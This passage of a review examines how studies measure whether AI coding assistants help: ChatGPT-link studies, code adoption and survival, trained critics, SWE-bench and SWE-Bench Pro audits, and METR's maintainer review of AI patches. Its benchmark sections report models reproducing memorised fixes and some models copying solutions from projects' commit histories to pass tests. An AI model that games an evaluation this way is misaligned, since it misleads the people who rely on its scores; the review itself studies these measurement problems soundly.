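| The published rule, counting those 121 as helpful | 549 | 686 | 80% |

The rate without brainstorming is a minimum because some of those 112 conversations may also have shown another sign of help. The choice of rule affects the rate far more than ordinary sampling error, which for 686 conversations is less than four percentage points in either direction.

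The strictest rule shows only how often the project visibly used what ChatGPT had proposed, so it misses help that required no code.

Brainstorming is the most doubtful of the positive signs. In one of the paper's examples, a developer built a prototype from ChatGPT's idea, and it makes sense to credit ChatGPT for that. In another, a developer who had been studying a problem commented that "these links may be useful". This comment shows that the person who shared the conversation hoped it would help, but doesn't show that it helped anyone. Presumably nearly everyone who shares a link hopes it will help, which is why the authors found 62% surprisingly low.

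The 121 threads with no stated fault raise the opposite problem. Counting silence as failure blames the assistant when maintainers are busy or the issue has low priority. It also penalizes recent links, which had less time to get a reply or a fix. Leaving the silent threads out avoids this, but assumes that ChatGPT helped in them as often as in the others. That is probably too generous, since a suggestion that works is more likely to lead to a commit or thanks than one that doesn't. The 80% rate is useful only as an upper limit, because it counts every silent thread as a success.

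Ehsani and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that no single sign is reliable. Developers may find an answer helpful without expressing gratitude, so the team combined several kinds of evidence to reduce misclassification. This does catch successes that a single sign would miss, such as a fix merged by a user who never commented on the answer, or a good explanation that didn't lead to a merged fix. But because any one sign is enough, each additional sign brings in its own false positives. A polite like or a vague plan counts as much as a merged fix. They mention gratitude for an unhelpful answer as a possible error but consider such cases rare.

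The combined rule is a clear improvement on treating every closed issue as a success, because it involves looking for evidence about the conversation itself, but it forces every case into one of two categories. Reporting 428 conversations with some sign of help, 137 with a stated fault and 121 unknown would have given readers the same information without treating a lack of comment as a judgment.

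### Thread-based labels for newer assistants

Later studies have applied similar labels to newer tools, though usually not to conversations between a developer and a chatbot. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments that coding agents left on pull requests in 341 Python projects. Each comment starts a thread that a developer can mark as resolved. Developers did so for 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's.

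These rates don't show which agent was the best reviewer. Of the comments that developers resolved, 88% of Cursor's and a slightly higher share of Codex's were about faults in how the code worked, whereas many of Copilot's were about documentation or alternative ways of writing the code. Developers may find it easier to correct documentation than to repair a fault. They can also mark a thread as resolved just to get it out of the way.

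The study also examined unresolved threads, where developers had replied to only 1,056 of 15,652 comments (7%). Cynthia and colleagues read a sample of 470 of these discussions and found that in 114 (24%) the developer had accepted the agent's suggestion but not marked the thread as resolved. In another 112, the developer explained that the code was written that way on purpose. If developers behave similarly in issue threads, the lack of any sign that an assistant helped is poor evidence that it failed. The outcomes of the other 93% of unresolved comments, which received no reply, are unknown.

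Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) handled silence better in *Copilot or Culprit?*. They examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, from January 2024 to September 2026, and identified 3,000 in which AI had found the bug or helped with the report, or in which maintainers suspected it had. A language model read the maintainers' replies and sorted the reports into valid, invalid and uncertain. A second model repeated the work, and human reviewers settled the disagreements.

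The uncertain category contained 43% of the reports involving AI in 2024 and 52% in the first nine months of 2026. Among reports of bugs that AI had discovered, the share was 62%. Projects closed 160 of these AI-discovered reports within 90 days, but 96 of the closed reports had no clear verdict, and 71 of those 96 had no follow-up comments. A rule that treated silence as failure would have counted all 71 against the AI, even though there is no sign that anyone had assessed them.

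Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 reports of AI-discovered bugs themselves, after checking each one. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and had not decided on the other 14. The success rate is 70% if undecided reports count as failures and 95% if they are left out. This gap is wider than for the ChatGPT conversations, where the figures were 62% and 76%.

This study also has the advantage of judging the AI's contributions separately from the bug. It found 265 pieces of material that reporters had explicitly described as AI-generated, and checked whether maintainers used them, asked for more information or rejected them. Maintainers rejected 54% of the AI's proposed fixes and 50% of the others. The gap was wider for reproducers, which are instructions or small programs that trigger a bug. Maintainers rejected 24% of those from AI and 5% of the others, although there were only 34 from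 AI.

The ChatGPT study did not measure how often a link to documentation or a suggestion from another developer would have passed the same test, so it is hard to say whether 62% is good or bad.

It has also become harder to repeat that study on current tools. *Unveiling the Role of ChatGPT in Software Development* (2025) still built its dataset, DevChat, by searching GitHub for links to shared ChatGPT conversations. But *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) searched for mentions of ChatGPT or Copilot by name, which finds uses that nobody linked to but doesn't provide the conversation. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues examined about 33,000 pull requests by coding agents to see whether maintainers had merged them, then read 600 by hand to find out why some had failed.

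*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that the developer's first prompt to a coding agent is often missing from the public record. An exception is when a developer assigns an issue directly to an agent. The issue then serves as the prompt, and the agent may respond with a pull request, so researchers can read both without anyone having to share a link.

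## Whether the assistant's code was used and kept

A project's code is better evidence that an assistant's answer was used than comments in the issue thread, which record what people thought of the answer. People can praise an answer and never use it. If an assistant proposed twelve lines of code and the next release contains them, somebody presumably thought they were worth including.

Researchers can choose looser or stricter measures of whether the assistant's code was used and kept. The loosest is adoption, which means that some of the assistant's code enters the project, as written or with changes. Merge is stricter because a maintainer has to accept the pull request that contains the code. Code survival, the fraction of the assistant's lines that remain in the final merged change, is stricter still. A few studies go further and check whether the lines are unchanged months later.

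Merging fits this order only loosely, because a maintainer accepts the whole pull request, not just the assistant's part. A developer can replace every line the assistant wrote and still get the pull request merged. In issue 412, the invoice bug, the maintainer merged the fix even though none of its code came from the assistant.

### Searching commits for ChatGPT's code

Das and colleagues collected 1,012 issues with ChatGPT links up to August 2024. ChatGPT had written code in 871 of the 1,152 linked conversations (76%). The researchers looked for adoption of this code only in the 360 issues with linked commits.

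For each of these issues, the team put the developers' added lines in one file and ChatGPT's code in another. They then ran CPD, a program that detects copied code, to find matching stretches of at least 50 tokens. A token is a basic unit of code such as a name, a number or a bracket, so 50 tokens usually take up several lines. The researchers sorted the matches by hand into three standard types of clone, the term for similar pieces of code.

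| Clone type | What may differ | Example, if ChatGPT wrote `date = to_local(due, zone)` |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Spacing, layout and comments | `date = to_local(due, zone)  # New York` |
| Type-2 | Also names and fixed values | `day = to_local(deadline, tz)` |
| Type-3 | Also whole statements, which the developer may add, change or remove | The same line, followed by a new one that checks for a missing date |

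(The examples are far shorter than a real match would have to be.)

CPD found ChatGPT's code in 46 of the 360 issues (12.8%). In 21 issues (5.8% of the 360), the code was a Type-1 clone, which Das and colleagues counted as unmodified use. It was a Type-2 clone in 9 issues and a Type-3 clone in 16.

The paper's conclusion describes the 12.8% as a share of GitHub issues, but that figure excludes the 652 issues without linked commits. As a share of all 1,012 issues, adoption falls to 4.5% and unmodified use to 2.1%. The 12.8% measures how often ChatGPT's code turned up when there was a code change to examine, while the 4.5% measures how often a conversation led to detectable use of the code. The 4.5% is a minimum for actual use, because developers may have used the code in some of the 652 issues without linking the commit.

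The search could also miss adoption in the issues it covered. It compared only added lines, so it couldn't detect a fix that only deleted code. In issue 412, for example, ChatGPT advised deleting the second time conversion. If the developer had done exactly that, CPD would have found no match. It would also have missed any fix shorter than the 50-token minimum.

Other matches may overstate ChatGPT's contribution. In 32 of the 46 cases (70%), developers had used ChatGPT to refactor code, which means improving its structure or readability without changing what it does. Das and colleagues conclude that developers relied on ChatGPT more to refine code than to write it from scratch. That is plausible, but refactored code still contains much of what the developer pasted in. If the developer then commits that code for the first time, some of the matching tokens may be the developer's own.

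The C++ result raises a similar doubt. CPD found matches in 14 of 27 C++ issues, compared with 14 of 154 for Python and 1 of 80 for TypeScript. The researchers found that the C++ developers had often asked ChatGPT to explain or document standard algorithms, such as finding the smallest number in a list. Programmers tend to write such algorithms in similar ways, so some of these matches could be coincidences.

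The results are very different when a sample starts from code already in a project. Grewal, Lu and colleagues, in *Analyzing Developer Use of ChatGPT Generated Code in Open Source GitHub Projects*, studied 3,044 ChatGPT snippets that developers had integrated into GitHub projects. They found a median of 54% of the generated lines in the project's code, and only 76 of the snippets (2.5%) changed in a later commit. Because the sample includes only code that developers had decided to use, these figures don't show how often developers make that decision, which a project would want to know before relying on ChatGPT for its issues.

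### Why one study found 13% and another 62%

Ehsani and colleagues judged 62% of ChatGPT conversations helpful, almost five times the 12.8% adoption rate in the other study. Both teams searched GitHub issues for shared ChatGPT links, and their collection periods overlap by almost a year, so the populations should be similar.

Most of the gap comes from what each team counted. Ehsani and colleagues' rate falls to 21% if only direct implementation counts as success. It falls further, to 16%, if the 190 unrelated conversations they left out are included, assuming none of them led to an implementation. Das and colleagues didn't discard unrelated conversations, so the closest equivalent in their data is the 4.5% of all issues.

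The remaining difference, between 16% and 4.5%, probably has several causes. Ehsani and colleagues' annotators accepted a pattern or design idea that reached a commit, while CPD needed 50 matching tokens. Das and colleagues also counted issues rather than conversations, and included only six programming languages. These effects can't be separated using the published figures. But changing the definition within a single dataset removes about 41 of the 58 percentage points between 62% and 4.5%, so the two studies' findings about ChatGPT differ much less than their headline figures do.

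### Code survival in pull requests by coding agents

A coding agent's logs record which code it wrote, so there is less need to compare text afterwards. It is harder to decide which part of a long collaboration should get credit for the result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, using 38,241 conversations between developers and the open-source coding agent OpenHands. They split each conversation into segments, each starting with a user's request and ending when the agent indicates that it has finished.

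Merge is a crude measure of a segment. Several conversations may contribute to one pull request, and if a maintainer merges it, every segment linked to it counts as a success. That includes a segment whose work the developer threw away the next morning. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated code survival for each segment *s*:

survival(*s*) = Σ lines in the final merged diff(*c*) ÷ Σ total lines(*c*)

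Both sums run over every commit *c* from the segment and count lines that the commit added or modified. Suppose an agent makes two commits while working on issue 412. The first has 30 lines, of which 20 are in the final merged change, and the second has 10, of which 4 are. Survival is therefore 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6. This is higher than the average of the two commits' separate rates, 0.53, because the formula gives the larger commit more weight.

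A line survives if the final change contains the same text in the same file, after minor normalisation. This test is stricter than clone detection, which can recognise code even when its variables have been renamed. If the developer renamed a variable that appears in all 24 surviving lines, survival would fall from 0.6 to 0, even though the program would do the same thing.

Of 151,837 segments, only 5,349 (about 4%) have a survival score and 9,750 (about 6%) have a merge outcome. Wang and colleagues had to trace each commit back to a segment, and they left segments unlabelled when the evidence was ambiguous, to avoid crediting the wrong one. Other segments produced no commit, for example because the user only asked a question. The labelled segments are probably not typical, since they come from work that got as far as a pull request.

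### Can a model predict which code will survive?

Few segments have labels, so Wang and colleagues trained critics, models that use a segment's log to predict whether the segment will succeed. Some critics learned only from the outcomes. Others also learned to recognise 24 features of the interaction, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user, which another language model had annotated in every segment.

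The researchers measured the critics' accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a critic gives a randomly chosen successful segment a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. A perfect critic has an AUC of 1, and one that scores segments at random has an AUC of 0.5.

With the 24 features, the best critic trained on survival scored 0.69 at predicting survival, while the critic trained on merge scored 0.58 at predicting merge. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that survival is the more fine-grained signal, and suggest that it is also less affected by things like whether a reviewer is available. They also point out that survival gives partial credit, while merge is all or nothing.

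The evidence for this is mixed. Without the 24 features, the two critics had almost equal AUCs, 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merge. Partial credit doesn't seem to explain the better result either. The critic that scored 0.69 was trained to count any segment with survival below 1 as a failure. Counting survival of at least 0.5 as a success lowered AUC to 0.54, and training on the exact fraction lowered it to 0.51. The advantage, if it is real, more likely comes from assigning the outcome to the right segment.

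A higher AUC also doesn't make survival a better measure of help, because each critic predicted a different outcome, and some outcomes are easier to predict than others. A three-line change is presumably more likely to survive intact than a 300-line one, so a critic could predict survival fairly well from the size of the change.

An experiment that used survival to choose training data gives more direct support. The team trained a language model on 3,673 segments whose code had survived completely, and its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 past GitHub issues, rose from 46.6% to 50.4%. Training on the same number of random segments gave 46.2%. This suggests that surviving code tends to come from better work, though the difference between the two training sets' results, 21 tasks out of 500, could partly be luck.

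Wang and colleagues also trained critics only on benchmark tasks, where success means passing the tests. On real conversations these critics did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.48 for merge and 0.45 for survival. But they also predicted test results poorly, reaching only 0.59 on SWE-bench Verified, which weakens the evidence that passing tests differs from producing code that developers keep.

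The annotated features show the mismatch more clearly. In the benchmark data, success was 21 percentage points less common when the agent had left its implementation incomplete. In real conversations, it was one point more common, a difference that was not statistically significant. This may be because developers often ask the agent to finish the job in the next segment, so the unfinished code can still be kept. Requests to remove or revert the agent's work were a much better warning sign in real conversations, where success was 13 points less common after such requests.

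### How much agent code developers commit

SWE-chat, a collection of almost 18,000 agent sessions by Baumann and colleagues, allows a similar calculation at an earlier stage. The sessions come from more than 700 public repositories whose developers installed Entire, a tool that logs their work with coding agents and links it to their commits. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. The researchers replayed all of the agent's edits in order and tracked which lines came from the agent and which were already there.

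The paper reports two rates that are easy to confuse. "Coding efficiency", the share of all lines written by the agent that ended up in the user's commit, was 59.4%. The "code survival rate", which excludes lines the agent itself replaced before the commit, was 65.4%. If an agent writes 100 lines in total, including 10 that it later replaces, and the user commits 60, efficiency is 60% and survival is 67%. The abstract uses the word "survives" for coding efficiency.

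Both rates cover the code only up to the user's commit, whereas Wang and colleagues followed it into the merged pull request. A line that the developer commits and then deletes during review counts as surviving in SWE-chat but not under Wang and colleagues' formula. The figures from the two studies therefore aren't comparable, even though both use the term "code survival".

Developers deleted 29.8% of the lines agents wrote without committing them, which was by far the main reason their code wasn't kept. Agents replaced another 8.1% themselves, typically after the user objected.

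Efficiency rose from 44.3% in the first release of the dataset, in April 2026, to 59.4% by September. Over the same period, the number of sessions more than tripled, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Agents may have improved, but new users, new projects and a different mix of agents could each account for some of the increase.

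The true rates are probably lower. When a developer abandons an agent's work entirely, the log usually doesn't reach the public repository, so the worst sessions tend to be missing from the data. The calculation also covers only the 48% of sessions whose lines the researchers could match unambiguously to a commit.

### Bad code that stays and good code that goes

Even a perfect record of which lines remain wouldn't show whether the code is good. In SWE-chat, developers kept more of the agent's work when they left nearly all the coding to it. Efficiency was 65.0% in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when the human and the agent both wrote code. But commits from the first group introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in the second. These counts come from a program that scans code for known patterns, and not everything it flags is dangerous. Still, the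 difference fits Baumann and colleagues' suggestion that high survival may reflect less scrutiny rather than better code.

Tracking code after it is merged gives its faults more time to appear. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked the lines that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 open-source repositories. By the end of 2025, developers had changed or deleted, on average, 28.0% of the lines from an agent's pull request and 34.5% of those from a human's. The researchers treat a change as neutral, because developers also change code to add features or adapt it to its environment. They also note that unchanged code may have defects that nobody has found yet.

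Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tried to separate corrective changes, such as bug fixes, from other changes in 182 repositories. Developers changed agents' code at about the same overall rate as human code, but the rate of corrective changes was 46% higher for agents' code. If that is right, a survival rate that counts every change alike would not show that agents' code needed more correction.

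The finding depends on how researchers decide that a change was a repair. Xia and Miller's classifier relied mainly on file types and words in the commit message, and used a language model for unclear cases. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied a similar design to their own data. The agents' code had a 32% lower rate of repairs than human code when labels were based mainly on keywords, but a 37% higher rate when language models assigned the labels. Neither difference was statistically significant. The language models agreed with human labels much better than keywords did, which makes the second estimate more credible, but the question remains open.

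Code that worked can also be deleted, so deletion is not necessarily a sign of failure. Suppose the agent's fix for issue 412 works perfectly for six months, and then the company replaces its spreadsheets with a web page and deletes the whole export feature, including the fix. This kind of situation is common enough to matter. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that only about a quarter of the commits that changed agents' code were repairs, a share similar to that for human code. Most of the other changes added features, improved the code or adapted it to something new.

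Measuring code survival at the time of merge avoids this problem, because the redesign happens after the merge. The measure can still penalise good code if the developer changes plans while the pull request is open. A later request may lead the agent to replace its own correct code, and the first segment then scores 0 even though its code did what the developer had asked for.

Any measure that counts lines can also depend heavily on a few large changes. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, a single pull request contained 42% of all the lines by Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, and developers later changed fewer than 5% of them. Across the repositories, Devin's code appeared to last slightly longer than human code when every line counted equally, but not as long when every pull request counted equally. Neither difference was significant once the researchers allowed for lines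 in the same repository tending to change together. In their checklist, the researchers recommend reporting both ways of counting, along with the share of lines from the largest pull requests. Reporting these would be just as useful when measuring how much code survives until merge.

### Help that leaves no matching code

An assistant's idea can be essential to a fix that contains none of the assistant's code. In issue 412, for example, the assistant's diagnosis was essential, but clone detection would find no match. Researchers recognise a fourth type of clone, code that does the same thing with different text, but tools that compare tokens can't reliably find it.

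An alternative is to measure how similar the assistant's code is to the developer's. *Patterns of Developer Adoption of LLM-Generated Code Refactoring Suggestions* (2026) matched each of ChatGPT's suggestions to the most similar changed file and measured their Levenshtein similarity, which is based on the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. The researchers then classified the developers' modifications by hand. This method can detect suggested code even after a developer has edited it heavily. But a low similarity is hard to interpret, because any two files in the same programming language share some text, and choosing the closest file makes a chance resemblance more likely.

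Rewritten code may be less common with agents, which edit the files directly. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 passages of agent code that developers had deleted before committing. Of these, 92 didn't reappear in any form, four reappeared with few changes, and four had some similarities to the committed code. Counting deleted lines as unused therefore seems mostly right for the code itself, but the developer may still have learned the right fix from a failed attempt.

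A bigger gap is that these measures don't credit advice given without code. Baumann and colleagues' survival figures reasonably leave out the quarter of sessions in which the human wrote all the committed code, since there were no agent lines to count. Das and colleagues' adoption rate, by contrast, includes issues with linked commits in its denominator even if developers had only brainstormed with ChatGPT. A developer who solved a problem with ChatGPT's explanation and wrote the fix alone would therefore lower the adoption rate but have no effect on the survival rate.

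## Passing tests and passing a maintainer's review

Adoption, merge and code survival rates all depend on which tasks an assistant was given. An assistant whose code lasts longer than another's may have had easier issues. A benchmark removes this problem by giving every assistant the same set of past issues and running the same tests on the results.

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's test files, since those changes probably included a test for the fix. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and discarded cases with installation errors or in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

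### How an old issue becomes a task

The changes each pull request makes to test files become the hidden tests, and its remaining changes become the reference solution, which researchers call the gold patch. The model gets the project's code from before the fix and a description of the issue, and has to write a patch without seeing the hidden tests or the gold patch. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) states that the description consists of the issue's title and body. In issue 412, the model would therefore miss the Berlin user's clue, which came in a later comment.

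The hidden tests include two groups that count towards the result:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch. They check whether the problem has gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the gold patch. They check whether the new patch has broken something that used to work.

The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. For a task *i*, with fail-to-pass tests F(*i*) and pass-to-pass tests P(*i*), the rule is:

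resolved(*i*) = 1 if the patch applies to the code and every test in F(*i*) and P(*i*) passes, and 0 otherwise

The resolve rate is the average over all *N* tasks:

resolve rate = Σ resolved(*i*) ÷ *N*

*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and the lack of a usable patch all count equally as failures.

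Issue 412 would qualify as a task because the developer wrote "Fixes #412" in the pull request and added a test. That test, for the New York invoice due on 3 March, is a fail-to-pass test. Suppose the project already had the same test for an invoice due in Berlin. The bug never changed dates in Berlin, so this is a pass-to-pass test. The table shows how three patches would do.

| Patch | New York test | Berlin test | Result | Is the bug fixed? |
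|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one of the two time conversions | Pass | Pass | Resolved | Yes |
| Delete both conversions | Pass | Fail | Not resolved | No |
| Keep both, but add five hours before writing the date | Pass | Pass | Resolved | No |

Deleting both conversions leaves every time in UTC. Midnight on 3 March in New York is still 3 March in UTC, but midnight in Berlin is 23:00 on 2 March, so the Berlin test fails. Adding five hours cancels the error for New York without breaking Berlin. An invoice in Los Angeles, eight hours behind UTC, would still show a due date one day early, but no test covers Los Angeles.

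### What the resolve rate gains and what it drops

The main advantage of judging a fix by tests is a clear result that anyone can check by running them again. The result doesn't depend on whether a maintainer was busy, somebody thanked the assistant, or a bot closed the issue for inactivity. Giving every model the same tasks also makes their scores comparable, at least in principle.

In practice, published scores are harder to compare because they don't all cover the same tasks. Most come from a subset of 500 tasks, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented as a more reliable test. Some of these tasks don't run properly on every system. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the research organisation runs 484 of them, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI estimates that its own exclusions make a negligible difference.

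The scaffold, meaning the software that lets a model search files, edit code and run commands, matters much more. Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. A resolve rate therefore measures a model and scaffold together, and two models are comparable only if they used the same scaffold.

The benchmark also leaves out much of what developers use assistants for. The model gets one description, can't ask what it means, and submits one patch, which no maintainer reviews. Few requests are unclear, because human annotators removed tasks with vague descriptions when OpenAI chose the 500. Since every task starts from a merged code change, the benchmark also excludes issues that were resolved by an answer without code, a workaround, or a sound decision not to act.

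The remaining tasks are quite similar. Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug fixes, and that annotators thought an experienced engineer who knew the code could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. According to *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), later variants cover other programming languages, issues with images and requests for new features. These variants involve a wider range of code changes, but an assistant can still succeed only by changing code.

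### Good patches that fail and bad patches that pass

Tests can pass a faulty patch (a false positive), such as the one that adds five hours, or fail a correct one (a false negative). The assistant's patch for issue 412 would be a false negative if the test required times to stay in UTC after loading.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified mainly to remove false negatives. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 original tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and OpenAI kept 500. In June 2025, Brand and Denain read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. They estimated that 5–10% of the 500 tasks were still flawed.

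OpenAI later found more. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details of the implementation that the issue never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, so any solution that gives the function another name fails.
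- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for behaviour that the issue did not ask for. One pull request had fixed three issues at once, but the task described only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks like the `get_annotation` one, but it evidently got through. They discarded any task whose tests stopped with an import error before the fix, because such an error often means that the model would have to guess a name. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which automates building such benchmarks, also found that tasks whose tests can't run before the fix make models look worse than they are.

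OpenAI audited only the tasks that were hardest for its model, where unfair tests are most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That share amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is still well above Brand and Denain's estimate.

An audit of this kind will also find few false positives, since it covers tasks that a model often fails. The other 362 tasks could include many where a bad patch passes. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request touched. Brand and Denain point to earlier research in which researchers ran the project's entire test suite and found that some passing patches broke other parts of the program.

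### When the model has already seen the answer

SWE-bench takes its issues from public projects, and AI companies train models on public code. A model may therefore have been trained on an issue and its fix before being tested on it, which researchers call contamination. The resolve rate would then partly measure memorization.

OpenAI first noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

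To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to elicit details of the fix. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the fix itself. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini output the description and the gold patch, including line numbers. These examples show that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but they don't show how much that raised the models' scores.

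Contamination and narrow tests make each other worse. When a test requires a name that isn't in the issue, a model that works out a good solution from scratch will usually fail, so the benchmark favors models that have memorized the original fix. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in real-world ability, stopped reporting scores on it, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

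### The benchmarks in late 2026

SWE-Bench Pro, released by the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Claude Fable 5 had a clear lead over Claude Opus 4.8 on this benchmark, but no measurable advantage in merged pull requests.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months, having estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reports a separate audit of the whole set, puts the share of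 unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The lower figure makes sense because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lax, which makes them too easy to pass.

The agents judged lax tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Another 23–25% of the tasks have different faults, most of which can make a correct solution fail. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, either by inferring the hidden requirement from the surrounding code or by already knowing the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

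Both benchmarks remain in use. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", though it still describes how it runs the tasks, blocking network access and deleting all later commits so that models can't look up the fix. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both attached warnings about memorisation to their own scores while continuing to publish them. Ganhotra proposes publishing every score with audit results, a list of hidden requirements, checks for leaks and a second score on the cleanest tasks. OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark, which makes that second score hard for anyone else to calculate.

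Other groups are trying to repair or replace these benchmarks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a paper on detecting tests that are too strict, cites several tools for auditing benchmarks automatically and a new benchmark named SWE-Bench Pro Verified. A more radical way to avoid contamination is to use code that was never public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from private company codebases, on which the best system, Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Code, had a resolution rate of 38.8%. But there are only ten tasks, so consistently solving one more would raise a system's score by up to ten points.

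### Would a maintainer merge the patch?

Even perfect tests would not measure whether a maintainer would accept a patch. In March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintained the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models: GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

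The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood at the time of each issue. METR didn't tell them whether a human or an AI had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for any rejection. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This favored the AI, since a real maintainer could reject a patch just for missing tests.

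In its main analysis, METR used only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and assumed that maintainers would have rejected the rest. It checked this assumption with 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests.

#### The human baseline

The reviewers also saw 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted about 68% of them. Most of the rejections were probably close calls, since the reviewers judged the human patches to be, on average, about 90% of the way to being mergeable. Still, the rejections are a reason for caution in any study that measures success by whether a change is merged, because that decision can vary with the maintainer and the year.

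METR used the 68% to correct for this inconsistency. If maintainers accept only 68% of patches that were good enough to merge, a model shouldn't have to reach 100% to match the human standard. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted rate = model's acceptance rate ÷ human acceptance rate

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 34% ÷ 68% = 50%. The automated test scores don't change because all the human patches pass the tests, so those scores are divided by 100%.

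The correction is sensible but imprecise. With only 47 human patches, the 95% confidence interval for the baseline is about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rate in this example could be from 43% to 63%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. The human patches may also have had an advantage, because a maintainer could have recognised code already in the project.

#### A gap of 24 points

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Based on the counts in METR's appendix, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, so the adjusted acceptance rate was about 32% and the unadjusted rate about 21%. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

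The gap varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the difference could reflect the project or the reviewer. But the gap appeared in all three projects, and it hardly changed when METR also counted patches that were at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Some broke other parts of the program, and others did not properly fix the issue. The benchmark's tests were never meant to judge style, so it was fair for a working but badly written patch to pass. Patches that didn't fix the issue were false positives that better tests could have caught.

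The mix of reasons for rejection also changed between models. The acceptance rate barely changed from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on it than the Claude models. A resolve rate alone would have shown the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but not the code quality problems that kept maintainers from accepting many more patches.

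#### Is the gap growing?

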